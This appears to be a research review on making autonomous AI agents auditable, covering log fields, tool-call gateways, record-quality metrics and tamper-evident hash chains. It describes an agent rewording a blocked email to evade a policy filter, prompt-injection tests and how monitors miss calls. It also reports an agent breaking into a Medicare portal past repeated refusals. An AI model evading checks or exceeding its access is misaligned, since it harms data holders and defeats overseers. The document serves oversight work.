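# Designing autonomous AI systems so that they can be audited

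## What an audit of an autonomous AI system must establish

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a goal by choosing and carrying out a series of actions. Most current agents combine a large language model with tools, which are programs the model can call to search files, query a database, send a message or make a payment. A person sets the goal but does not approve each step. In an audit, someone independent of the work examines whether a system or an organisation met stated criteria. Designing an agent for audit means building it so that the auditor can later find out what the agent did, whether the rules allowed it and who is accountable for it.

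Mökander (2023), in *Auditing of AI*, dates modern auditing to 1844, when the British Parliament passed the Joint Stock Companies Act, which required company directors to give investors audited financial statements. Shareholders wanted some control over professional managers whose daily decisions they did not see. A firm that delegates work to an AI agent is in roughly the same position as those shareholders, although Mökander warns against applying assumptions from accounting uncritically.

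*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an audit from accountability and auditability. Accountability is the goal, and it means that somebody can determine whether an agent followed the rules and assign responsibility if it did not. An auditable system makes this possible by producing, preserving and exposing enough trustworthy evidence. The paper's central claim is that no agent system can be accountable without auditability.

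Waltersdorfer, Sabou and colleagues (2024), in *AuditMAI*, define auditability from the auditor's side instead, as the ability to obtain accurate and relevant artefacts (logs, documents, version numbers) for answering concrete audit questions. Auditability in this sense depends on the question. In two industrial projects they worked on, one auditor wanted to know whether a particular run had finished successfully, while another needed to know whether the software had checked users' consent when it collected their data. A log of completion states would be enough for the first auditor but would not show whether the software had checked consent.

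### How auditability differs from monitoring and explainability

Monitoring means watching an agent while it runs so that an operator can step in. It uses much of the same data as an audit, but Nian and colleagues argue that good dashboards are not enough to make a company ready for auditors. A dashboard may record prompts and tool names but omit approvals and the caller's identity, and leave its records unprotected against editing. That could be enough for an operator, but an auditor could not tell from it whether the agent had followed a rule. Nian and colleagues also argue that blocking bad actions does not remove the need to investigate them. Blocking reduces the risk at the moment of action, but someone may still have to explain why the software stopped one email and allowed the next.

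Explainability concerns whether a person can follow how a system reaches its outputs. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) distinguishes it from transparency, the availability of information about a system's design, data and use, and from auditability, the capacity for systematic and independent evaluation against predefined standards. On this account, a system can be auditable without being explainable, though explanations help. That seems right for agents. An auditor can establish that an agent emailed a customer's data without approval, even if the auditor doesn't know why the model chose that action. A fluent explanation from the agent is not evidence that anyone approved the email.

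*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, makes similar distinctions in its companion report on agents. Auditability is one of the report's ten principles for managing the risks of agents, and is separate from runtime assurance (checking behaviour during execution), legibility (opening the agent's reasoning to scrutiny), traceable identity and human oversight. The principles overlap in practice, since the example practices for auditability include real-time access to logs for monitoring.

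### From flight recorders to agents

In 2021, a few years before today's agents, Falco, Shneiderman and colleagues proposed in *Governing AI Safety through Independent Audits* that "highly automated systems" be built for independent audit. They meant systems that analyse data, make a decision by algorithm and then act on it automatically, with consequences for people, and they had cars, medical devices and trading software in mind. Companies and governments had already published dozens of sets of ethical principles for AI (a survey they cite covered 84), but Falco and colleagues thought these gave engineers little practical help. They asked instead for a risk assessment before the system goes into use, an audit trail of its operation, and adherence to the rules of the place and industry where it operates.

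Falco and colleagues modelled the audit trail on the flight data recorder, which others had already suggested for robots. They noted that logged data is only one input to an investigation, because accident investigators also take witness testimony and collect forensic evidence, and people then have to interpret all of it. They also noted that responsibility can spread across several parties. Suppose a self-driving car gets a flat tyre, a local garage repairs it, the repair throws off the sensors and the car crashes. An insurer who wants to know the cause needs a documented chain of everyone who handled the car. Falco and colleagues expected insurers, courts and government agencies to enforce audits.

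The proposal modeled its audit rules on financial accounting, with a binary outcome of compliant or non-compliant. This part has aged less well, because work on agents has since added a third outcome for cases where the record contains too little information to decide.

An audit requires more of the record when the system is an agent. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, treat agency as a matter of degree. A system has more of it when its objective is vaguer, it affects the world more directly, it pursues goals more and it plans further ahead. A classifier that scores an application for a human decider ranks low on all four, and in their view it needs only a conventional audit of the model. A procurement agent that reads invoices, matches them and raises exceptions, with nobody approving the steps in between, ranks high.

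When a person reads a score and rejects an application, an investigator can ask them a year later what was on the screen, which rule applied and whether anything looked odd. When an agent decides without a person involved, the audit record (the stored evidence of the run) is the only source of such information. The record must therefore show what data the agent had, what it tried first, which rule permitted the step and on whose instruction it acted. Testing before release cannot replace this record, because an agent's behaviour at run time is difficult to predict from such tests alone, as *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* notes.

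Many companies compromise by requiring approval at a few chosen steps, so a person witnesses only part of the agent's work. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, distinguishes a confirmation in the agent's own chat window from a grant, which is a permission that a separate server issues. A grant can specify the recipient and the attachment, which ties the person's consent to what the agent then sends. Neither a confirmation nor a grant shows what the person understood.

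### An example: the disputed email

In an example adapted from Nian and colleagues, a company's agent writes to outside contacts on an employee's behalf.

1. The agent reads customer records.
2. It drafts an email and tries to send it.
3. A policy check blocks the email.
4. The agent changes the text and tries again.
5. An employee approves the new version.
6. The agent sends it.
7. The next day the recipient reports that the email disclosed information it should not have.

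A sparse log might record only two of these events, the database query and the sent email. An auditor could not then tell a clean execution from a retry that bypassed the policy.

An auditor may need to see the actions that a system's checks blocked, and the reason for each block, to tell an oversight from an evasion. Suppose an agent sends an email containing a customer's account number spelled out in words, which the check does not recognise. If this was an oversight, the first draft already spelled out the number, the check blocked it because a standard disclaimer was missing, and the agent added the disclaimer. If it was an evasion, the first draft had the disclaimer but gave the number in digits, and the agent spelled the number out after the check blocked it. The sent email is identical in both cases, so an auditor cannot distinguish them if the system logs only successful actions.

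### Five questions and a verdict

Nian and colleagues reduce the auditor's task to five questions and give each a slot in a formal verdict:

$$V = (s, c, \nu, r, \sigma)$$

| Auditor's question | Slot | In the email case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What happened? | $s$, the action under audit | Which email went out, to whom, with what text and attachments |
| In what context? | $c$, the execution context | The block, the rewriting and the approval, in their order |
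| Did it comply? | $\nu$, comply or violate, under a stated policy | Whether the sending kept a named rule, such as "external email needs prior approval" |
| Who was responsible? | $r$, the responsible component or chain | The employee who gave the task, the agent, the mail tool, the approver |
| Can the evidence be trusted? | $\sigma$, the integrity guarantee | What would reveal that someone edited the log after the complaint |

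They attach measures to each slot, covering how much of the evidence exists and how usable it is.

The compliance slot takes only two values, but checking a rule against a record can have a third outcome, *undecidable*. If the log doesn't record approvals in any form, an auditor can't determine from it whether the email had prior approval, however many other events it contains. The auditor can then report that the record is insufficient, but not whether the agent complied. Zhao says that when a server has lost the log that should hold a permission, reporting a violation would be an error, because the permission may have existed.

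The rule requiring prior approval for the email is a structural policy, meaning that a machine can check it from recorded fields. The agent followed this rule, since an employee gave approval. The recipient's complaint concerns a different kind of rule, something like "do not disclose information that could identify a customer". Nian and colleagues concede that their framework cannot yet decide such rules from a record. An audit could therefore return "comply" on every structural policy without resolving the complaint. A company can narrow this gap by using structural policies as stand-ins for such rules, though they cover only the cases their author foresaw. One of Nian and colleagues' examples forbids any external network call after access to a given class of data unless a sanitising step comes in between. A log that marks data classes and sanitising steps would be enough to check this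 rule.

### Are all five necessary, and are they enough?

Nian and colleagues argue that the verdict is incomplete or untrustworthy if any of the five answers is missing. The email example mostly supports this. If the log contains the call to the mail tool but not the text, nobody can check whether the email contained the disclosed information. If the log omits the block and the retry, the two histories look the same. If it omits the approval, nobody can tell whether the approval rule was followed. If it names only the agent, the auditor cannot tell whether an employee asked for those customers' data to be sent or the agent went beyond its instructions. And if the company could have edited the log after the complaint, the recipient has little reason to believe it.

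Protecting a record from editing does not answer the audit's other questions either. *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (2026) gives some examples. A record can pass its integrity checks and still be false. An agent can sign the record of an action that breaks policy. A company can leave an event out of the log it lodges with an outside party.

Still, the argument that the five conditions are necessary depends on the verdict being a tuple with five slots, one for each condition. If every audit must produce such a tuple, the conditions follow almost immediately, but later work by Zhao, who also co-wrote *Auditable Agents*, suggests that not every audit must. In a case constructed for teaching, a firm claims that a person approved every email with an attachment that its agent sent outside the firm in March. The mail gateway delivered one such email for which the permissions log, which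 is complete for the period, holds no approval. This refutes the firm's claim, which is a useful verdict even though it leaves open who is responsible. The slot for responsibility is therefore necessary for accountability, which by definition includes assigning responsibility, but not for every useful audit.

The five conditions also depend on one another, as Nian and colleagues say. Without protection against editing, an auditor cannot trust the other four answers, and a policy check cannot operate on actions missing from the record. This dependence limits their claim that each condition can fail while the rest hold. In the email case, if the approval step is lost from the record, an auditor also cannot tell whether the approval rule was followed.

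Nian and colleagues acknowledge that they have no formal proof that the five conditions are sufficient. They argue informally that any proposed sixth condition either reduces to one of the five or only constrains how people design audits. They treat timeliness, the delay between a violation and its detection, as part of compliance, and privacy as a limit on what a company should collect. Agents with physical bodies or real-time safety constraints, they allow, might need further conditions. They have not yet done a complete audit of a deployed system that measures all five conditions together, so the tuple is a specification that has not been tested as a whole procedure.

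Completeness of the record is probably the hardest thing for the scheme to handle, because an auditor cannot count actions that nobody wrote down. Zhao reasonably treats completeness as a refinement of "what happened", but a trustworthy answer then requires something like a second record that the agent does not write, such as the mail gateway's log. *Auditable Agents* has the auditor work from the audit record alone, and its definition of auditability does not restrict who writes that record.

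The tuple also leaves out the auditor. Ghanem and Al-Bander grade an audit's independence by who controls the auditor, whether the auditor and agent share components such as a family of models, and who could have altered the evidence. Only the grade for evidence overlaps with $\sigma$. Shared components matter because companies now also use AI agents as auditors. Suppose that an agent and an auditing agent each miss a certain fault one time in five. Both miss it one time in 25 if their misses are independent, but one time in five if their misses always coincide, which is as often as the agent would miss it without an audit.

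The recipient of the email will care whether the audit is independent, although Nian and colleagues could fairly reply that independence is a property of the audit and not of the agent system. Verma and colleagues report that outsiders do not regard companies' internal audits as credible and independent, partly because companies rarely share the results.

### A run, a model or an organisation

The verdict tuple fits a single run of an agent, with one action, one context, and one chain of people and programs. The auditor uses the audit record as evidence to establish what happened during that run.

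An audit of the model examines how it tends to behave across many situations, such as whether it rewords a blocked message until the filter lets it through. A single log cannot establish such a tendency, even if it records an evasion, so the auditor has to test the model on many inputs or examine its internals. Mökander calls such audits technology-oriented because they assess the system's properties and capabilities. A good result does not show that the agent complied in the disputed case, because a model that rarely evades filters may have done so this time.

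An audit of the organisation that develops the model, which Mökander calls a process-oriented audit, examines governance structures and quality management. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) applies this approach to the safety and security practices of the leading AI companies, with a scale of assurance levels for how much confidence an audit can give. In the email case, an auditor would ask whether the developer had tested for evasive retries before release, what it found, and whether it told the companies that deploy the model. The auditor would find the answers in test reports, minutes and interviews, and hardly any of them in the log of the run.

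Responsibility for the email may well lie outside the run. Mökander, drawing on research into engineered systems, notes that most accidents come from flawed requirements or handling errors rather than the failure of a technical component. If an auditor found that the agent had evaded the filter, they would still need to identify who specified a filter that recognises account numbers only in digits, and who decided that the approving employee did not need to see the blocked draft.

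## Recording the agent's actions so that rules can be checked

To send an email, a language model produces a tool call, which is structured text that names a tool and its arguments (here, the recipient, text and attachments). Ordinary software then runs the tool. A program placed between these two steps can record each call before it takes effect, without relying on the model's own account.

### The path of a tool call

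Yuan, Su and Zhao (2026), in *AEGIS*, describe an open-source program of this kind. In the email example its steps would run as follows.

1. The model proposes a call to the mail tool, with the draft as an argument.
2. A small library in the agent's software intercepts the proposal, sends the tool's name and arguments to a separate server (the gateway) and pauses the agent.
3. The gateway extracts all the text from the arguments, down to 32 levels of nesting, and compares it with 22 patterns for known dangers, such as commands hidden in a database query or a credit card number on its way out.
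4. The gateway checks the call against the company's policies.
5. It allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person, who sees the full arguments and the reason for the alarm.
6. It records the decision, with a signature that makes later changes detectable. The tool runs only if the gateway or the person has allowed the call.

Many monitoring products log a call only after the agent has attempted it, which is too late to block it. For an auditor, the main benefit of intercepting calls earlier is that blocked calls are logged too. *Governed MCP* (2026), for example, describes a design that writes an audit record for every decision, including refusals.

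Rule checks and logs both have to include the arguments of each tool call, as well as the tool's name. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a design for agents that manage cloud servers, gives the example of a tool that changes how many copies of a service are running. Such changes are routine, but setting the number to 0 shuts the service down. A list of permitted tools that included this one would allow both kinds of call, and a log of tool names alone would not show which kind the agent had made.

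A gateway also misses calls that bypass it. Yuan and colleagues' program, Aegis, for example, does not cover calls made outside its library. If an agent is allowed to run scripts, it could write one that sends the email directly, and the gateway would record only a request to run a script. *AgentBouncer* (2026) intercepts the requests that a tool makes to the operating system and the network while it runs, so the script's connection to a mail server would appear as a separate request. However, this method produces many more events.

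### What an event has to contain

Each action needs more than one log entry. *Don't Prompt Your Agents. Equip Them* (2026) separates the model's intention, the call and the result into three events. Yu (2026), in *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited*, proposes one entry before each action and another when it finishes or fails. If the software crashes while sending an email, for example, the log shows that the action started but not that it ended, so the auditor knows the email may have gone out. If the software wrote an entry only on completion, the log would not show the attempt.

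Yu's entries have fields for the time, session, action, phase and details. Nian and colleagues describe each step by its type, input, output, time and context, which includes the state of any approval and the chain of callers. The email case needs all of these fields and a few more.

| Field | In the email case | What an auditor cannot settle without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time and run identifier | When each step of this run took place | Whether the approval came before the sending |
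| Caller | The agent, and the employee it acted for | On whose instruction the agent acted |
| Phase | Proposed, blocked, approved, executed or failed | Whether a logged call ever ran |
| Tool and full arguments | The mail tool, recipient, text and attachments | Whether the text contained the account number |
| Rule and decision | Which check blocked the first draft, and why | Whether the rewriting was an evasion |
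| Earlier attempt | A link from the second draft to the blocked one | Whether the second call was a retry |
| Approval | Who approved, when, and which version | Whether the approval covers the email sent |
| Data class | Customer data or public data | Whether restricted data came before an external call |
| Result | The mail server's acceptance or its error | Whether the email left the company |

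According to Nian and colleagues, current records rarely represent retries and approvals as identifiable phases. If the record does not link attempts, an auditor who finds two similar calls a minute apart has to guess whether the agent was retrying or writing to two people. An approval recorded only as "yes" would look the same even if the agent changed the text after the employee read it. Aegis gives a reviewer five minutes to respond, and its log should distinguish a refusal from an expired request, since only the refusal shows that a person made a decision.

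### Measuring a record

Nian and colleagues define measures for how good such a record is. Let $S_{rel}$ be the policy-relevant actions in a run (tool calls, database queries, approvals and the like), and let $\hat F(s)$ be the fields about action $s$ that an auditor can recover from the record. The *action coverage rate* is the share of relevant actions that left any trace at all:

$$\mathrm{ACR} = \frac{|\{s \in S_{rel} : \hat F(s) \neq \varnothing\}|}{|S_{rel}|}$$

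*Record fidelity* concerns only the actions that did leave a trace, $S_{cov}$. It is the average share of the fields needed to reconstruct an action, $F_{obs}(s)$, that the record preserves:

$$\mathrm{RF} = \frac{1}{|S_{cov}|}\sum_{s \in S_{cov}} \frac{|F_{obs}(s) \cap \hat F(s)|}{|F_{obs}(s)|}$$

*Lifecycle phase coverage* is the share of a run's phases that an auditor can identify from the record, and *gap burden* is the total size of the missing phases, in steps or time. The *structural policy decidability rate* is the share of structural policies for which the record yields "comply" or "violate" instead of "undecidable".

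Suppose the email run had ten relevant actions. The agent queried the database five times, read a template, tried to send the email but was blocked, and saved a new draft. The employee then approved the draft, and the agent sent it. The log has no place for approvals, so it contains only the other nine actions. Reconstructing an action requires five fields, and the entries for the five queries lack one of them, the data that the database returned. The company has four policies: the agent may query only the customer table, every email must carry a disclaimer, no attachments may go to outside addresses, and external email needs prior approval.

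| Measure | Calculation | Value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Action coverage rate | 9 of 10 actions | 0.90 |
| Record fidelity | (4 × 1 + 5 × 0.8) / 9 | 0.89 |
| Lifecycle phase coverage | 4 of 5 phases (research, first attempt, revision and sending, but not approval) | 0.80 |
| Gap burden | The approval | 1 step |
| Policy decidability rate | 3 of 4 policies | 0.75 |

The auditor still can't tell whether anyone approved the disputed email, even though these values look good. The decidability rate gives every policy the same weight, including the one that matters most after a complaint. The gap burden depends on whether gaps are measured in steps or in time. If the employee took three hours to approve the email, the same gap is either one step or three hours long.

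Suppose instead that the log recorded the approval but lost one of the five queries. Action coverage is again 0.90, but the checking program now reaches a verdict on all four policies, so the decidability rate rises to 1. If the lost query was the one that read a forbidden table, the program would find only permitted queries in the remaining entries and return "comply". A missing event is in this respect worse than a missing field, which makes the program return "undecidable".

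The measures also depend on their denominators. Nian and colleagues treat a run with no relevant actions as having full coverage and give a company with no policies a decidability rate of 1, so a company could improve its score by writing fewer rules. Calculating coverage also requires knowing that there were ten actions. A developer can set that number in a scripted test, but normal operation again requires a second record, in this case the database's own query log. Nian and colleagues leave the acceptable values to each deployment and give no guidance on how to set them.

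### Why one missing field can defeat many rules

The undecidable policy in the example illustrates a general result that Nian and colleagues prove. Each structural policy $\pi$ has a set of required fields $F_\pi$. Let $S_\pi$ be the steps whose entries could help to decide it, which for the approval rule include the approval as well as the sending. An auditor can decide the policy only if those entries together supply every required field:

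$$F_\pi \subseteq \bigcup_{s \in S_\pi} \hat F(s)$$

If one required field appears in none of these entries, the condition fails and the policy is undecidable. Nian and colleagues say this is not a deep result, and it follows almost directly from what "required" means. It matters in practice because developers usually fix a log's format once, for all runs. If the format has no approval field and approvals leave no trace elsewhere, later analysis cannot recover them, however long the log. An auditor then cannot check the rule on external email, or any rule that large payments need two approvals or that a manager must agree before the agent deletes records.

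The condition is necessary but not sufficient. A log may satisfy the formula because it contains approvals for other emails in the run, yet contain none for the disputed email, so the auditor still can't tell whether that email was approved. The condition is also too strict for compound rules. Under the rule "external email needs prior approval and may go only to existing customers", an auditor who knows that the recipient was not a customer can report a violation without knowing anything about approvals, but the formal definition makes the rule undecidable. A company can avoid this problem by splitting compound rules into their parts.

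A company should therefore set its rules before it designs the log format. If it lists each rule and the log fields needed to check it, it can see before the agent's first run which rules it will be able to check.

### Tests of interception

Yuan and colleagues tested whether a checkpoint on every tool call is practical. They gave Aegis 48 attacks built from documented techniques, including 11 that hid commands in database queries and 11 prompt injections (instructions planted in material that the agent reads). Aegis stopped all 48 before the tool ran. It wrongly flagged six of 500 harmless calls (1.2%), all of them database queries with an "or" in their conditions, which also occurs in a common attack. Across 1,000 calls on a local installation, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of delays were at most 23.1 milliseconds. A user would hardly notice this, because a language model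 typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds to respond.

The result on delay is more convincing, because other groups also report small delays. Uchibeke (2026), in *Before the Tool Call*, measured a median of 53 milliseconds for a similar checkpoint that also produces a signed record, though he works for the company that developed the checkpoint. In *Governed MCP*, adding an entry to the log took less than a thousandth of a millisecond. None of these figures includes the time a call spends waiting for a person.

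The perfect score on attacks is weaker evidence, because Aegis searches for known patterns and the attacks came from known families. The test mainly confirms that the patterns work as written. Even if the 48 attacks had been a random sample of all attacks, Aegis could plausibly have caught every one while having a true miss rate of about 6%. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that Aegis may miss new variants. A pattern filter in *Governed MCP* caught only about 13 of 50 adversarial prompts in a different test set, and that design relies on a slower check by a model for what the filter lets through.

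More importantly for an audit, Yuan and colleagues measured blocking, false alarms and delay, but not the quality of the record. Nian and colleagues, two of whom also co-wrote the Aegis paper, credit Aegis with directly supporting four of their five conditions, all except responsibility. They base this on the fields Aegis writes, and do not report its action coverage or record fidelity on any set of runs.

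### What existing agent software records

Nian and colleagues also scanned six well-known open-source agent projects (OpenHands, Generative Agents, SWE-agent, Gorilla, MLAgentBench and CodeAct) with Agent Audit, their own group's program that searches source code for security flaws without running it. It reported 617 security findings and rated 269 of them critical. About 64% of the findings concerned tools that don't validate the input the model gives them.

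They infer that software with such basic flaws is unlikely to produce trustworthy audit records. This is plausible, but as they acknowledge, security findings are only a proxy for auditability. A tool that runs any command the model gives it is dangerous, but it may still log every command in full.

They also treat the findings as a lower bound on the problem, which is doubtful because scanners raise false alarms. Only 134 of the 617 findings were in the highest confidence tier. When they ran a later version of the scanner on OpenClaw, a popular open-source assistant, automatic sorting marked 615 of 680 findings as likely false positives. Most of these reflected OpenClaw's deliberate trust in its plug-ins, so the rate may be different for the six projects, but the raw count still can't be taken as the number of real flaws.

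Aegis and Agent Audit come from the group that argues for auditability, and Nian and colleagues say that replication by others would strengthen their case. Some evidence from outside the group also supports it, and more directly. *Architectural Design Decisions in AI Agent Harnesses* (2026) examined the software around the model in a collection of agent projects. It found no trail of security events in 40% of them, structured records with times, users and operations in 20%, and tamper-evident records in 5%. So probably only about a quarter of the projects had records that a machine could check rules against, and even these may lack an approval field. Yu likewise describes logging in current agent frameworks as inconsistent.

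### Volume and sensitive content

Full records grow quickly. If each of the ten actions in the email run produces an entry for the proposal, the decision and the result, the run leaves about 30 entries. A company with 10,000 such runs a day would collect 300,000 entries, not counting the system requests that AgentBouncer intercepts. Writing an entry takes almost no effort, but somebody has to store, search and interpret them all.

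Logging full arguments also records customers' data and sometimes passwords. Li, Li and Li (2026), in *Defensible Design for OpenClaw*, list access tokens leaking through logs as a typical weakness of deployed agents. They also warn that text controlled by an attacker can distort a log. For example, an incoming message could contain a line that looks like an entry recording an approval. Keeping such text in a separate field from those the gateway fills in makes such forgery harder.

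Nian and colleagues suggest recording only what the policies require, redacting the rest, or storing a hash (a short code computed from the content) in its place. Each method loses some information. An auditor with only a hash of the email could confirm that the recipient's copy matches what the agent sent, but could not search a month's emails for account numbers. A record limited to what current policies require may also lack a field that a later policy needs. Nian and colleagues do not establish which of these methods keep enough detail for an audit.

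### Rules that need a judgement of meaning

It is harder for a program to check whether a text identifies a customer than whether an approval exists. One approach is to ask a second language model, but doing so on every tool call is too slow and expensive for some companies. *AgentTrust* (2026) therefore applies 170 fixed rules first and consults a model only on ambiguous calls. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) draws up one plan per task from the user's objective and the list of available tools. Ordinary code then compares each call with the plan, and a reasoning model examines only the calls the code flags.

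Both designs can fail to send the model a harmful call that looks ordinary. In the email case, the agent's task was to write to outside contacts, so a call to the mail tool fits the plan. A rule that looks for digits will also miss an account number spelled out in words. *AgentTrust* mentions, as future work, making the model the main judge where the budget allows.

A model's verdict is also a judgement, and unlike a fixed rule, the model may give a different verdict on the same text the next time. A useful record would therefore mark whether each decision came from a fixed rule or a model, and would keep the model's version and the text it assessed. A machine still could not settle whether the policy was followed, but a human auditor could read the text and reach their own view.

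### Records that nobody reviews: the Medicare portal

A complete record is of little use until someone examines it. Nian and colleagues define *audit detection latency* as the time between a violation and its detection:

$$\mathrm{ADL} = t_{detect} - t_{violate}$$

The formal definition of $t_{detect}$, however, is the earliest moment at which the violation *can* be determined from the record. A log that shows a violation one second after it happens therefore has a latency of one second, even if nobody opens the log for a year. The time until somebody determines the violation needs a separate measure, as does the time until they tell the people affected.

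A 2026 case shows how long it can take to document and report an agent's actions. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the case from emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI had given an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, the task of researching medical spending. On 18 June US time, the agent broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, nearly eight weeks later. The company notified the government four weeks after that, on 10 September, by emailing an address for cybersecurity tip-offs from the public. Services Australia, the agency responsible, didn't notice the email for almost 36 hours.

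Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal, Accesses Non-Public Files* reports that OpenAI says it became aware of the breach in August. The company found it during a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, OpenAI started this review after its agents attacked the AI model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July.

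OpenAI must have kept some record of the run, because its September email described how the agent had made the server carry out instructions, read parts of program files and settings, listed files, and created a small test file and read it back. But the company reviewed that record late. Published accounts do not show whether the record was complete, whether an automatic check raised an alarm in June, or whether someone overlooked one. Even less is known about the Australian side. *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) reports that the government's investigation would examine why its own systems had not detected the breach. Better logs would not have shortened the four weeks between OpenAI's internal documentation and its email, because that was a delay in reporting.

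Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that the portal had repeatedly refused the agent's requests before the agent found a way around the blocks. A program can search for a series of refusals followed by a success at the same site without interpreting what the agent was trying to do. Such a search might have alerted someone to this run in June if OpenAI's records marked refusals as separate events, but it is not known whether they did.

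OpenAI also told Services Australia that its review had found no evidence of access to patient-level records. The strength of that assurance depends on how many of the agent's actions the reviewers could see, and OpenAI's email, as published, does not give a figure. There is independent reason to believe the assurance, because the defence minister, Richard Marles, said the portal held only aggregated data and no patient histories.

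## Protecting the record against alteration and omission

Even a log with every field an auditor needs is weak evidence if the company that keeps it can edit it unnoticed. Cryptography can make edits detectable with little overhead, but it helps much less when events were never logged.

### Hash chains

A cryptographic hash function turns data of any length into a short code of fixed length, called a hash or digest. The widely used SHA-256 produces a 32-byte hash. The same data always gives the same hash, and changing a single comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different texts with the same hash.

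A hash chain computes each hash from the current event and the hash before it:

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\|\, e_i)$$

Here $e_i$ is the $i$-th event, $\|$ joins two pieces of data end to end, and $h_0$ is a fixed starting value. The table applies this to four events from the email example, using invented codes much shorter than real ones.

| Event | Original hash | Hash after an edit to event 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
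| 1. The check blocks the first draft | a3f1 | 0be7 |
| 2. The agent submits a second draft | 7c20 | 91d4 |
| 3. The employee approves it | e95b | 5a3c |
| 4. The mail tool sends it | 48d6 | f028 |

Suppose someone changes event 1 to read "the check allows the first draft". Each hash depends on the one before, so all four will differ from the originals when an auditor recalculates them. Deleting an event or swapping two would also change the last hash. An auditor who has kept only the last hash, 48d6, can therefore detect any change to the four events. A draft standard for agent logs uses such chains, and a developer can chain records of a model's training in the same way.

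### Signatures and outside anchoring

A chain that only the company holds does not protect the record from alteration by the company. The company can edit event 1, then recalculate and replace all four hashes, and the new chain will be as consistent as the original. It can also delete event 4, the last entry. The remaining entries still form a valid chain, but they now show an approved email that the agent apparently never sent.

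Signing solves part of this problem. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines a signature as a mark that only the holder of a key can produce but anyone can verify. An intruder who can edit the log but lacks the key cannot sign the altered version. In *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026), the software that runs the tools signs a receipt for each call with a key the model cannot reach, so the model can't forge a receipt for a call that never happened. But a company that holds the key can still edit the log and sign the new version.

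To protect the log from its own tampering, the company has to give the last hash to somebody it does not control, which engineers call anchoring. If it sent 48d6 to its auditor on the evening of the email and edited the log the next day, the auditor would find that the chain now ended in f028. The auditor could not read the email's text from the hash. The company could also send the hash to a timestamping authority, which signs it together with the time, or publish it in a public log. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that if the company runs an append-only log itself, others still have to trust the company.

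These methods are much older than AI agents. *NovaFabric* (2026) traces them to Haber and Stornetta's linked timestamps, and to Schneier and Kelsey's logs for computers that an attacker may later take over. Its contribution is to combine signatures, outside timestamps and a public-style log for the record of a whole agent run.

Anchoring protects only the entries that existed when the company handed over the hash, so a company that anchors once a day can still rewrite entries added since the last anchoring. Similarly, Nian and colleagues note that signing an old log now cannot show that nobody changed it earlier.

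### Merkle trees

To check one entry against the last hash of a chain, an auditor also needs all the later entries. A Merkle tree avoids this by combining hashes in pairs. For the four events, the company hashes each event separately, which gives $L_1$ to $L_4$, and then computes:

$$L_{12} = H(L_1 \| L_2), \qquad L_{34} = H(L_3 \| L_4), \qquad \text{root} = H(L_{12} \| L_{34})$$

It anchors only the root. To prove later that the log contained the approval, it gives the auditor event 3 and two hashes, $L_4$ and $L_{12}$. The auditor computes $L_3$ from the event, then $L_{34}$, then the root, and compares the result with the anchored one. The auditor never sees the other three events.

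Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof. For a million events, the proof needs 20 hashes, because $2^{20}$ is 1,048,576, and takes 640 bytes at 32 bytes per hash. With a hash chain, the auditor might need nearly all of the million entries.

Certificate Transparency, the system of public logs for website certificates, already uses Merkle trees to record billions of certificates. *Right to History* (2026), which proposes a similar log for agents, explains that such a tree also supports consistency proofs, which show that a later version of the log only added to an earlier one. If an auditor and a court compare roots, the company therefore cannot show them different histories.

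### Four levels of integrity

Nian and colleagues grade the protection of a record on four levels.

| Level | Protection | What an auditor can detect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0, none | No means of verification | Nothing |
| 1, append-only | The storage refuses deletion and reordering, but no hashes bind the entries | Nothing from the entries alone; the auditor has to trust the storage |
| 2, hash-chained | Each entry depends on the one before | Edits, unless the editor also recalculated the later hashes |
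| 3, signed | The writer signs entries or batches | Edits by anyone without the signing key |

Aegis, which signs and chains its entries, reaches level 3. The scale is useful for a quick comparison, but it covers only the technique, not who controls it. If the company holds the signing key, it can rewrite a level 3 log. A level 2 log whose last hash goes to an outside auditor every evening would protect the recipient of the email better.

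*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it. Three kept an append-only log, but it was written by that same software, and the other 13 had no such log. A language model made these judgments by reading source code, though a model from another company agreed on 15 of the 16 and also found no framework that qualified.

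### Agent Flight Recorder

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) combines a chain, Merkle trees and anchoring, and measures what each adds. The recorder intercepts each tool call and logs the proposed action, the policy check, any human approval, the command that ran, its effects, the sources the agent had read, the versions of the code, and who delegated the task. It leaves out the model's reasoning because this varies between models and because providers may forbid customers to log it.

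The recorder chains the events and, in the main tests, closes a batch (an "epoch") after every 100. It builds a Merkle tree over batch $t$, with root $M_t$, and links that root to the previous batch:

$$R_t = H(M_t \,\|\, R_{t-1})$$

It then writes the 32-byte value $R_t$ to a public blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers maintain. If somebody later deletes a whole batch, the next batch will not match the one that now precedes it.

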